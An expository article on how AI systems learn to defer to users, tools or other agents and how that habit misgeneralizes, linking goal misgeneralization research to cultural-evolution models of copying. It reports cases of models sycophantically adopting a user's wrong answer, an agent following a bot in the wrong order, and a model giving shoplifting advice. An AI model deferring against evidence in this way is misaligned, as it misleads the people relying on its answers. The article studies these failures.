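# When learned deference to other agents misgeneralizes, and what cultural evolution predicts

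## What is learned deference, and what does it mean for it to misgeneralize?

Learned deference is a habit, acquired in training, of letting another agent's actions or statements determine one's own. For example, a game-playing artificial intelligence (AI) agent trained beside an expert learns to follow the expert, and a chatbot learns to rely on its user's statements or search results. The habit helps wherever the other party is usually right. It misgeneralizes when a system keeps deferring in a new setting where the other party is usually wrong, even though the system has the skills to do better. Research on this problem can draw on the concept of goal misgeneralization from machine learning, and on decades of models and experiments in cultural evolution that examine when people and other animals do well to copy one another.

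### Social learning, individual learning and deference

*Social Learning Strategies*, by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, defines social learning as any learning made easier by observing or interacting with another individual or its products. Including products extends the definition to learning from documents and tools as well as from live companions. Individual learning, which biologists also call asocial learning, means finding out for oneself by trial, search or reasoning. It usually has drawbacks. An animal that learns by trial and error uses time and energy, misses other opportunities and may expose itself to predators. An AI system uses computation or gives up reward while it explores.

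*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a novice mushroom forager. The novice could taste each species and remember the results, but might die before learning which ones are safe. Following an experienced forager is safer.

Deference is narrower than social learning. It means letting another agent's action or statement decide one's own, in place of one's own evidence. In Taylor-Davies's simulations, some foragers defer in this strict sense by repeating another agent's choice to eat or discard a mushroom. Others treat the other agent's opinion as evidence, update their own beliefs about which mushrooms are edible, and then choose for themselves. Deference is not always riskier, because copying a wrong choice affects only one trial, while a wrong opinion can also distort a belief-updating forager's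 later choices.

The source is whoever or whatever the learner defers to: an expert partner, a user, a tool, a document or another AI agent. Source reliability is the probability that following the source gives the right result in the learner's present situation, so it can fall when the situation changes even if the source stays the same. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, point out that copying someone who succeeds in their own circumstances may not help a learner whose circumstances reward different behaviour. For example, a forager with thirty years' experience in one country may be a poor guide in another, where a poisonous species resembles a familiar edible one.

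A single bad outcome is also weak evidence that deferring was a mistake. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. A policy of deferring is good or bad depending on how well it works across the situations in which the learner applies it.

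### Four kinds of source for an AI system

The clearest case of an AI system following a partner is the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which was trained to pick up information from an expert and use it after the expert had gone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the task in which the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. A partner bot visits them in the correct order. The trained agent follows the bot and typically gets the order right on its first try.

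When a language model defers, the source is often the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and added a statement that the user believes a particular wrong option. A model that switches to that option has deferred to the user, and researchers call this habit sycophancy when it goes beyond what the evidence warrants. In another condition, a lookup tool that the model had called returned the wrong answer. Accepting such a result as the answer is tool-following. Both are forms of what Shapira and colleagues call in-context updating, in which the model revises its answer because of information in the text it is given. Much of this updating is desirable, as when the text supplies a missing fact or corrects an outdated one.

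AI systems can also defer to one another. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of the same model to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test only a limited number of inputs, but in some runs all five could read and write on a shared message board. A copy defers to a peer when it bases its predictions on data points the peer posted and tests none of them itself.

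### Where the habit comes from

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns an action. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The designer chooses what earns reward but leaves open how to earn it. In the sphere task, the agent earned reward only for its own visits to the correct spheres and lost reward for visiting wrong ones. It received no reward for following the bot, although training included a side task of predicting the bot's location, which pushed the agent to keep track of it. The agent learned to follow the bot because this was an easy way to collect the sphere reward.

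Language models start differently, with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of human writing. Predicting well requires using what a passage has already stated, so models probably have some tendency to build on information in the context before anyone rates their answers.

Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three steps (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They first fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstration responses written by people. Next, they show raters pairs of responses and use the raters' choices to train a reward model, whose scores predict which response people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The learned preference model replaces a hand-written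 reward function (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the reward is an estimate of human judgment that includes any errors the raters made.

A language model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools, files or messages. Software runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it as text, and the cycle repeats. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, each agent had up to 160 steps to run commands, edit files, write Python code and, where there was a message board, read it or post to it. Each step can bring in text that someone or something else produced, so an agent has many more occasions to defer than a chatbot answering one question.

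### Goal misgeneralization

Developers train a policy on one set of situations and use it on another. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues observe that training selects a policy by its score on the training situations, and that two policies can score well there but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of the model and the algorithm to favor some solutions.

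This is true of any failure to generalize. Goal misgeneralization also requires that, in the new setting, the system is still capable of the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They say a system has a goal if an observer can describe its behaviour as performing some task well. The system doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or any desire to reach it.

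*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described agents that keep their capabilities but pursue the wrong goal. In its best-known example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game could still get through new levels but no longer went after the coin. Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, and one of their cases involves a language model that relies on its user. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues, in each of which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of consulting the user at least once before answering.

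When a policy instead acts incompetently in a new setting, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the failure capability misgeneralization. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the bot skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Greater competence does not fix this second kind of error and can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a policy that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate world model lets the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

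Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the reward is wrongly specified and the behaviour that scores best is not what the designers want. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits several goals, and the system learns an unintended one. A language model that agrees with mistaken users could be an example of either. If raters rewarded agreement even when the user was wrong, the model learned to agree from faulty feedback. If the users in the training data were always right, agreement and accuracy earned the same reward, and the model may have misgeneralized by learning to agree rather than to be accurate.

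Telling these apart requires knowing what the feedback was, and often nobody outside the developer does. Shah and colleagues had this problem with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspected goal misgeneralization because they guessed that training had included few harmful questions and had mostly rewarded informative answers. But they left the case open because the raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the feedback may have favoured the harmful answer.

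### The simplest rule for deference

When should a learner defer? A simplified version of the model by Pérez Velilla and Smaldino gives an answer in a few lines. Set the payoff for the right behaviour at 1. A learner who works alone finds the right behaviour with probability s, pays a cost k for the effort, and loses a further β when wrong. The expected payoff is

1 − β(1 − s) − k.

A learner who follows a source of reliability r pays a cost ℓ for doing so. Suppose that an error hurts just as much whoever it came from (the full model lets the two penalties differ). The expected payoff is then

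1 − β(1 − r) − ℓ.

Deference pays when the payoff from following is the larger, which rearranges to

r − s > (ℓ − k) / β.

The learner should follow the source when the source's reliability exceeds the learner's own by more than the extra cost of following, divided by the error penalty. If following and finding out have the same cost, the learner should go with whoever is more reliable. Following usually has the lower cost, which makes the right-hand side negative, so a source somewhat less reliable than the learner can still be worth following. Suppose a forager identifies mushrooms correctly 80% of the time at a cost of 0.2, and can follow a companion at a cost of 0.05. With an error penalty of 1, the companion is worth following at any reliability above 65%. Halving the penalty lowers the threshold to 50%, while a larger penalty moves it up towards the learner's own accuracy.

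Early models of cultural evolution led to much the same expectation about people. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* summarizes it as the expectation that people should learn socially when exploring alone has greater drawbacks or succeeds less often. To apply this rule, a learner has to estimate how reliable the source is now and how well they would do without it.

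### Why training can leave out the condition

If the source always clears the reliability threshold in training, the policy "follow the source" produces the same actions as "follow the source if it is reliable enough, and otherwise find out alone". The two policies earn identical scores, so the reward does not favor the conditional one. If estimating reliability takes even a little time or computation, the unconditional policy has a slight advantage. This is the structure that Shah and colleagues describe, with "do what the source does" as the unintended goal. It also fits the conditions in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which holds that goal misgeneralization requires either training that lacks diversity or a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not in use.

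Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their account shows only that a system could learn either policy, not that it will learn the unconditional one. Some evidence against the proxy during training is not enough to prevent a system from learning it, however. In one of their experiments, an agent in a simple grid world earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields made sense. The agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for shields, so training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Yet in 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. By analogy,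 a few encounters with an unreliable source may teach a system very little about when to stop following it, while regular encounters might teach it a good deal.

The resulting errors can be hard to classify. A system that has always had a good source may never have practised finding things out alone. If it then follows a bad source because it can do nothing else, the failure is closer to a missing skill than to a wrong goal. Under the definition by Shah and colleagues, the classification depends on whether a little further tuning would bring out the independent behaviour.

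### Cultural evolution and the question of when to copy

Cultural evolution is the study of how behaviours, beliefs and techniques spread and change as individuals learn them from one another. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) dates its mathematical form to two models that the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published in 1973. Genes pass from parents to offspring, but a cultural trait can also come from a peer, a chosen role model or an unrelated member of the group. Learners therefore have some choice about whether to learn from others, and from whom. According to Kendal and colleagues, theory predicts that they should be selective, because indiscriminate copying is rarely beneficial.

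That is the question a designer faces with an AI system that defers, and the mathematics carries over fairly directly. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino assume only that learning rules become more common in proportion to their payoff advantage, whether through biological inheritance or because individuals adopt rules with higher payoffs. Reinforcement learning also favours behaviour that earns more reward, though it adjusts one policy's parameters, while evolution changes the mix of rules in a population. Taylor-Davies draws a similar comparison from biology, describing simulated evolution as a crude form of learning to learn, in which each forager learns about mushrooms within its lifetime and selection across generations shapes how it learns. The sphere agent also learns the order of the spheres afresh in each episode, while training shapes how it finds that order. The analogy is weaker once training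 stops. Selection continues to act on a population when its environment changes, but developers usually hold a model's parameters fixed in use, so a habit of deference that is no longer useful can persist until somebody retrains the model.

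## When does copying others pay?

In the threshold rule from the previous section, the source's reliability is fixed. That is reasonable for one forager with one companion, but in a larger group the source may have copied someone else, so the source's reliability depends on how many people still learn things for themselves. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) worked out the consequences in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, using a model simple enough to solve by hand, and decades of later theory about copying start from it.

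### Rogers's model

Imagine a population in which only one behaviour works at any given time, and that behaviour is worth b to anyone who has it. Individual learners pay a cost c and always find it, so each earns b − c. Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Between generations the environment changes with probability u, and a change makes every old behaviour useless. (Rogers used two behaviours and two states of the environment, but the reasoning is the same.)

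Let p be the share of copiers, and let r be the probability that a copier is right, which is the source reliability of the previous section. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same, which has probability 1 − u, and the person copied was right. That person was an individual learner with probability 1 − p, and so certainly right, or another copier with probability p, and so right with probability r. Once r has settled down, it must satisfy

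r = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pr],

and solving for r gives

r = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − u)p].

Rogers reached the same formula by tracing each copied behaviour back to its discoverer. The chance that the discovery lies t generations back is p^(t−1)(1 − p), and the chance that it still works is (1 − u)^t. Summing the product of the two over all t gives r. Copying gets worse as it spreads because the copied behaviours get older. Their average age is 1/(1 − p) generations, which is two when half the population copies and ten when 90% do.

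Suppose the right behaviour adds 1 to an agent's payoff, finding it subtracts 0.2, and the environment changes in one generation in ten. The payoffs then depend on the share of copiers as follows.

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
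| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

While copiers are rare they earn more than individual learners, so they become more common. Past a certain share they earn less, and individual learners gain ground. The population settles where the two payoffs are equal, that is, where br = b − c. This requires r = 1 − c/b, or 0.8 in the example. Putting that value into the formula for r gives the share of copiers:

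p = (c/b − u) / [(1 − u)c/b] = 0.1/0.18 ≈ 0.56.

More than half the population now copies, and everyone earns 0.8 on average, exactly what they would earn if nobody copied. The population spends less on learning, but this saving is cancelled out because only 89% of its members now behave correctly, down from all of them.

Even if the environment changes only once in a hundred generations, copiers are still right just 80% of the time. Copying works better in a more stable environment, so the share of copiers grows, reaching 96% in this case, until copying no longer has an advantage. The average in the table peaks at about 0.82, when roughly a third of the population copies. The population does not stay at that point because an individual learner can still gain by switching to copying, and each switch makes everyone else's information a little older.

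The first copier takes a behaviour from someone who was certainly right a generation ago, and so gets an expected benefit of b(1 − u). This is more than the b − c an individual learner gets only if u is smaller than c/b. In the example, copying cannot spread if the environment changes in more than one generation out of five. Rogers used this kind of reasoning to suggest that tradition should matter more for hunting techniques than for diet. The availability of different foods may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide, while hunting techniques stay useful for a long time and are hard to work out by trial and error.

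### Why the result looks like a paradox

Rogers was answering an argument, made in the debate over human sociobiology, that natural selection would have removed the capacity for culture if culture did not make people fitter. His model is a counterexample because selection favours copying until most of the population does it, yet nobody ends up better off. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) point out in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* that this is not inherently paradoxical. Copiers rely on information that individual learners produce, and the more copiers there are, the less fresh information there is for each. Economists have found much the same problem in models where several players explore uncertain options and can see one another's results. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, players in these models leave exploration to others,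 and the group explores less than would be best for it.

The result is surprising because human culture clearly does help. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the example of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out with a select crew and three years' supply of food and spent the winter of 1846 at King William Island. Ice trapped the ships, food ran short, and everyone died. The Netsilik had lived on the same island for almost a millennium. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and his crew survived.

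Rogers's copiers could never gain this much, because any individual could have found the same behaviours alone with modest effort. He acknowledged that his model leaves out four things: copiers learning more often from successful individuals, learners favouring behaviours that work, people improving on what they copy, and people choosing between copying and individual learning according to how good the available information is. Adding any of these could change the outcome, but a learning bias doesn't always help. Conformist bias, a disproportionate tendency to follow the majority, can cause problems when the environment changes.

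### Copying that makes learning better

In 1995, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that Rogers's result holds as long as the only benefit of copying is to avoid the effort of learning. Copying raises average fitness if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. This can happen when people rely on their own judgement only where the evidence is clear and copy otherwise. Those who learn for themselves then make fewer mistakes, so there is better information to copy. It can also happen when people start from a copied behaviour and improve it. Improvements then build up over generations, as they did in the Inuit parka, with its carefully chosen skins and specialized stitching.

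A model in Boyd and Richerson (1996), *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, shows how much difference a choice between the two kinds of learning can make. Individual learners acquire a useful skill with probability δ, at a cost C_I. Social learners look at n random members of the previous generation. If at least one of them has the skill, the social learner acquires it at a cost C_S. If none does, the social learner tries to learn it alone, on the same terms as anyone else. The skill is worth D, the environment changes with probability γ, and the capacity to learn socially has a fixed cost K, for example in brain tissue. Social learning spreads when

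[1 − (1 − δ)^n] (1 − γ) [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K.

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n models acquired the skill, and the second is the chance that the skill still works. The last bracket is the benefit of copying the skill, which combines a better chance of getting it with a smaller loss of payoff from learning. Suppose individual learning works half the time and lowers the learner's payoff by 0.2, copying doesn't lower it, a learner looks at three models, and the skill is worth 1 in an environment that changes in one generation out of ten. The left-hand side is then about 0.55, so social learning spreads even if the capacity for it lowers payoff quite a lot.

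When the condition holds, social learners do better than individual learners, whatever the proportion of each in the population. In Rogers's model, this advantage disappears as copiers become more common, because they produce no new information. In this model, social learners still produce new information because they learn for themselves when nobody they can see has the skill. However, the model makes the demanding assumption that learners can recognize a skilled individual.

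### Copying and then checking

In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a critical social learner, who copies first, checks the result, and learns individually only if the copied behaviour fails.

Suppose that everyone in Rogers's example learns this way, and that the check is free and never wrong. Every member of the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, either by copying it or by finding it after a failed copy. A copied behaviour therefore works unless the environment has just changed. Nine times in ten the learner gets the full value of 1 for nothing. The tenth time, the learner pays 0.2 to find the new behaviour. The average payoff is

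b − uc = 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98,

compared with 0.8 in Rogers's mixed population. Neither of the simpler strategies can break in. Among critical learners, someone who copies without checking earns 0.9 and someone who always learns alone earns 0.8.

The strategy also works well when individual learning often fails. If individual learning succeeds only half the time, a population of pure individual learners averages 0.3. Critical learners average about 0.87, because each success spreads to others and only the failures need another attempt. Enquist and colleagues also found that the strategy's stability hardly depends on the success rate of individual learning. They call it evolutionarily stable (once it is common, no rival can spread) unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning.

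All this depends on the learner being able to check whether a copied behaviour works. Rendell and colleagues' version of the model explicitly assumes that a learner can know that a behaviour does not fit the environment without knowing what would. This feedback has to arrive before the damage is done, and the learner has to be able to tell a wrong behaviour from bad luck. A rat that nibbles a new food and feels slightly ill gets useful feedback, while a forager who swallows a deadly mushroom gets it too late. Similarly, a coding agent can run a program it has copied and see whether the tests pass, but a chatbot that accepts a user's claim about a historical date will often get no signal before it answers.

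We can also use the example to estimate roughly how good the check has to be. Suppose learners never reject a behaviour that works but notice only some of the failures. If they notice half, the population average falls from 0.98 to 0.89. If they notice fewer than about three in ten, it drops below 0.8, and the population would do better without copying. The harm from undetected errors compounds because the next generation copies them.

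Checking also takes effort, and the model limits how much is worthwhile. Among critical learners, checking raises a learner's payoff by u(b − c), the chance that the copied behaviour is out of date multiplied by the gain from replacing it. This benefit is 0.08 in the example, but only 0.008 if the environment changes once in a hundred generations. If the effort of checking lowers the payoff by more than the benefit, the individual learner does better not to check. When u is zero, checking has no benefit, and an AI system that trains only with reliable sources is in this position.

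Location matters too. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a square grid, letting them copy and reproduce either only among their eight neighbours or anywhere on the grid. With the local restriction, plain copying could spread even when it pushed average fitness below that of individual learners, a worse outcome than any Rogers found at equilibrium. Under other conditions it raised average fitness. Critical learners usually solved both this problem and the one Rogers found, as did "conditional" learners, who try individual learning first and copy only if it fails. But plain copying beat both strategies under some conditions. One reason to expect checking to lose sometimes is that a critical learner in this model has to keep the result of its second attempt, so one that rejects a nearly right behaviour and then fails to find a better one can end up worse off.

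### The social learning strategies tournament

These models compare a few strategies that theorists thought of in advance. For *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) held an open competition, offering €10,000 for the best computer strategy for combining copying with individual learning. They received 104 entries.

The strategies controlled agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. Each behaviour had its own payoff, drawn from a distribution with many low values and a few high ones, and each payoff had some chance of changing in every round. An agent could do one of three things in a round:

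- Innovate, which revealed a random behaviour new to the agent, with its exact payoff.
- Observe, which showed what one or more other agents were doing at the time, with some error in the behaviour or its payoff.
- Exploit, which meant performing a known behaviour. Only this move earned anything.

Every move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Agents died with probability 1/50 per round, and those with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which normally inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under a range of conditions.

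Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, as did the runner-up. Across all entries, strategies that did a larger share of their learning by copying tended to score higher. Good strategies also spent little time learning, since learning earned nothing, and learned mostly when payoffs had just fallen, a sign that the environment had changed. When the organizers altered discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

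Discountmachine also took account of the age of its information. It estimated what a behaviour was worth now by combining the payoff it remembered, w, with the average payoff of all behaviours, m:

expected payoff = w(1 − q)^i + m[1 − (1 − q)^i].

Here i is the number of rounds since the agent got the information, and q is its estimate of how often payoffs change. Suppose that a behaviour paid 10 five rounds ago, the average payoff is 2, and payoffs change in one round out of ten. The agent then estimates that the behaviour now pays about 6.7. As the information ages, this estimate moves towards the average. Rogers's copiers don't discount old information, so they treat a discovery from ten generations ago the same as one from last year.

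Copying did well even though it took as long as innovating and often failed to teach the agent anything. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues explain copying's success by the fact that agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so an observer sees behaviours that others have already filtered. The tournament used an exponential payoff distribution, which makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. If innovating yields a random behaviour with an average payoff of 1, copying an agent that performs the best of two behaviours yields 1.5 on average, and copying one that performs the best of five yields about 2.3.

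This filter can partly replace the checking that a critical social learner does. The tournament's organizers conclude that learners may not even need to evaluate which form of learning to use, provided that those they copy have chosen from at least two options. This condition matters because copying performed poorly in simulations that removed the filter. Copying could easily fail in the same way when an AI system defers to someone whose behaviour has not been through a comparable selection. Unlike an expert who plays a game for points and does what has worked before, a user who guesses at a date has probably not tried several dates and kept the one that worked best.

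Very rapid change also limited the advantage of copying, but only at a surprisingly high rate. When discountmachine competed against a version of itself that only innovated, the innovate-only version gained a foothold only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round. Copiers also needed a source of new behaviours. When nobody innovates, copying errors can still introduce new behaviours by accident. Without such errors, strategies that relied exclusively on copying could not sustain high payoffs in a population of their own. Discountmachine still won the tournament without these errors, because its rivals supplied the innovations.

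A strategy can win without being good for the population it takes over. When the organizers ran each finalist alone, those that had placed higher in the tournament tended to have lower average payoffs. When all the finalists played together, average payoffs were lower than some lower-ranked strategies achieved alone. This is a harsher version of Rogers's result, since the heavy copiers won and left the group worse off than it could have been. The tournament leaves out much that matters in real groups. For instance, agents could not recognize one another, so no strategy could choose to copy a particular expert. A later version replaces the submitted strategies with language model agents.

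### People and AI systems that learn from each other

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI system to Rogers's model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. Language models learn from human writing, and people now learn from language models. If the AI system knows only what people know, and people stop finding things out for themselves because they can ask it, everyone could end up with outdated information.

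The simulation has 1,000 people, and the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Individual learning carries a small penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time once that penalty is included. Copying another person or learning from the AI system carries no penalty. The AI system's accuracy is reset after every step to the population average. People with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving, compared with 85% for the others, and newcomers inherit the survivors' ways of learning.

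Rogers's result held. Collective world understanding, the population's average score for having the right behaviour, settled at 0.58 both with individual learning alone and with free access to the AI system. Making the AI system easier to learn from or more reliable, relative to human sources, did not change the average.

Collins and colleagues then compared several ways to improve matters. One prevented people from using the AI system when learning from it was less likely to succeed than learning alone. This is close to the threshold rule in the previous section and is good advice for an individual. It greatly reduced reliance on the AI system but did not change the population's average. The likely reason, as in Rogers's model, is that people keep using the AI system as long as it beats individual learning, and as they do, its accuracy falls until it no longer does.

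Checking the answer afterwards worked better. The average rose when people consulted the AI system, rejected its output if it was wrong, and then learned for themselves. This is because a person who can try both sources and recognize a failure will be right about 84% of the time if the AI system is right 58% of the time and individual learning succeeds 63% of the time. The AI system then learns from a better-informed population, and the next person starts from a better answer. The gain held at all three rates of change tested, though it was smaller when the world changed very fast. Like the earlier models of critical learning, this one assumes that people can recognize a wrong answer, but the paper cites evidence that people may accept a model's incorrect output as correct.

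The remaining strategies concern the AI system itself. Updating it more often helped only up to a point, which depended on how fast the world was changing. Updating it too rarely did harm, particularly in a fast-changing world. Collins and colleagues also let the AI system learn individually, as real systems can by running code or acting in the world. If this learning took little effort and usually succeeded, the whole population's understanding improved substantially, whether or not people checked. If it took little effort but often failed, the AI system spread its mistakes to everyone, and checking became much more important. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system adds reliable discoveries of its own or only passes on what people already know. The simulation does not show how far real systems do either. It has a single AI system and a single right behaviour for everyone,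 and Collins and colleagues describe it as highly simplified.

In a last set of simulations, each time someone learned from the AI system, their success rate at learning alone fell by a tenth, so after seven uses it was less than half its original level. Even a population of critical learners then had a lower average than before, because the individual learning they fell back on had become unreliable. When people could also learn from other people, though with a larger penalty, the population shifted towards human sources and kept its average high. Phasing out the AI system after a while also let a population recover.

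## Which copying rules fail when the environment changes?

Rogers's copiers imitate somebody at random, but real learners can be more selective. They can copy only in some circumstances, only certain people, or only behaviours that seem to work. Biologists call such rules social learning strategies. A learner can follow one without being aware of it, and Kendal and colleagues stress that the same individual may use several at once and switch between them.

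Each copying rule uses an easily observed cue as a proxy for whether a behaviour works here and now. When the environment changes, the cue may look the same even though the behaviour has stopped working. How long this mismatch lasts depends on the cue.

### Copying when learning alone is costly or uncertain

Some rules specify when to copy but not whom. Two common ones are to copy when learning alone is risky or takes a lot of time or effort, and to copy when uncertain, for instance because one's relevant experience is lacking or out of date.

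Both rules use the learner's own situation as the cue for copying. In the threshold rule r − s > (ℓ − k)/β, k is large when individual learning is difficult, and s is small when the learner is uncertain. Either makes copying more attractive, but neither is evidence about r, the reliability of the source. The rules therefore work only if other people remain reliable when the learner is not. This is usually true when the learner is a newcomer who lacks the residents' knowledge, but not just after a change that affects everybody. Everyone is then uncertain and has a reason to copy, but hardly anyone has learned what works in the new environment.

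The rule of copying when uncertain can also fail to trigger, because someone whose habit has stopped working may still feel sure of it and ignore the few people who have noticed the change. A related rule, copying when dissatisfied with one's current payoff, reacts sooner because a fall in payoff is a sign of change.

### Copying the successful

A learner can also imitate people who have done well, using cues such as a large catch, good health or wealth. Success is a good guide only if the copied behaviour produced it, still works and suits the learner. Learners often cannot tell which of a successful person's habits produced the success. Kendal and colleagues point out that learners may copy any of the person's traits, even a haircut.

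Luck can mislead learners who copy the most successful individual, even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose a safe crop always yields 5 units, while a risky one has a 30% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing, averaging 3. A learner looks at ten farmers, five growing each crop, and copies whoever had the best harvest. If the farmers' luck is independent, at least one risky crop succeeds 83% of the time, so the learner will usually choose the worse crop.

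In a changing environment, past success can be a worse guide to whom to copy than current payoff. Wealth may show only that someone did the right thing ten years ago. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* describes a model in which simulated learners discover from experience how much weight to give different facts about other people. In more variable environments, they learned to give less weight to others' past success, to their age and to what most people were doing, and more weight to the payoffs others received. When the environment was highly variable, many came to prefer the minority's choice.

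Whether copying the successful or conforming to the majority works better after a change can depend on the level of uncertainty. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* simulated populations that combined individual learners with either success-copiers or conformists. The population with success-copiers adapted best after a change when uncertainty was low, but the population with conformists earned more when uncertainty was high. This is probably because one person's good result may be luck, while the choices of many people average out some of the luck.

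### Copying the prestigious

Skill can be hard to judge directly. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of hunting large, widely scattered game, where a hunter's returns depend on much besides ability. Learners can instead notice whom others admire, listen to and imitate.

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains how this cue could have arisen. Natural selection favoured people who could pick out skilled models and copy them. These people needed to spend time near their models to learn more, so they came to offer respect and favours in return for access. Once many people did so, a newcomer could see who received the most respect and start by copying that person. Prestige in this sense is freely given, unlike submission to someone who threatens you.

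The newcomer relies on other people's judgement of skill. This works only if those people judged correctly and withdraw their respect when the skill stops being useful. Jiménez and Mesoudi find the evidence on whether people judge skill correctly hard to interpret, because many studies measured formal position or perceived skill instead of prestige and actual skill. In one of the better studies, of Hadza hunters in Tanzania, hunters' reputations predicted their aim with a bow, their strength in pulling it and their knowledge of animal calls, but not their eyesight.

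The second condition can fail when a society changes quickly. In one Tsimane village in the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters still received more respect even though hunting was becoming less important. But they had no more influence than others in settling community disputes, while formal education and fluency in Spanish did predict influence. Age can fail as a cue for a similar reason. Older people have had longer to learn, but that helps less if conditions have changed since they learned.

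Prestige can also spread beyond the skill that earned it. Kendal and colleagues cite research in Fiji, where villagers trusted a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. Newcomers also pay attention to people who already receive it from others, so prestige may persist for a while without fresh evidence of skill.

### Copying the majority

The simplest way to learn from a group is proportional copying, in which a learner copies a random member. If 60% of the group use a behaviour, the learner has a 60% chance of acquiring it, and the behaviour's share stays at 60% on average over any number of generations. A learner with a conformist bias has a more than 60% chance of adopting the majority's behaviour.

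The standard model supposes that each learner looks at three random people. If all three behave alike, the learner does the same. If two of the three use a behaviour, a proportional copier adopts it with probability 2/3. A conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of the bias and runs from 0 to 1. If only one uses it, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the behaviour's share in the next generation:

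p' = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. With D = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 60% rises to 62.4% in one generation, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. A behaviour that starts at 40% falls by the same amount, to 37.6%. The change speeds up at first as the majority grows. After ten generations, the first behaviour has reached 97% and the second has fallen to 3%.

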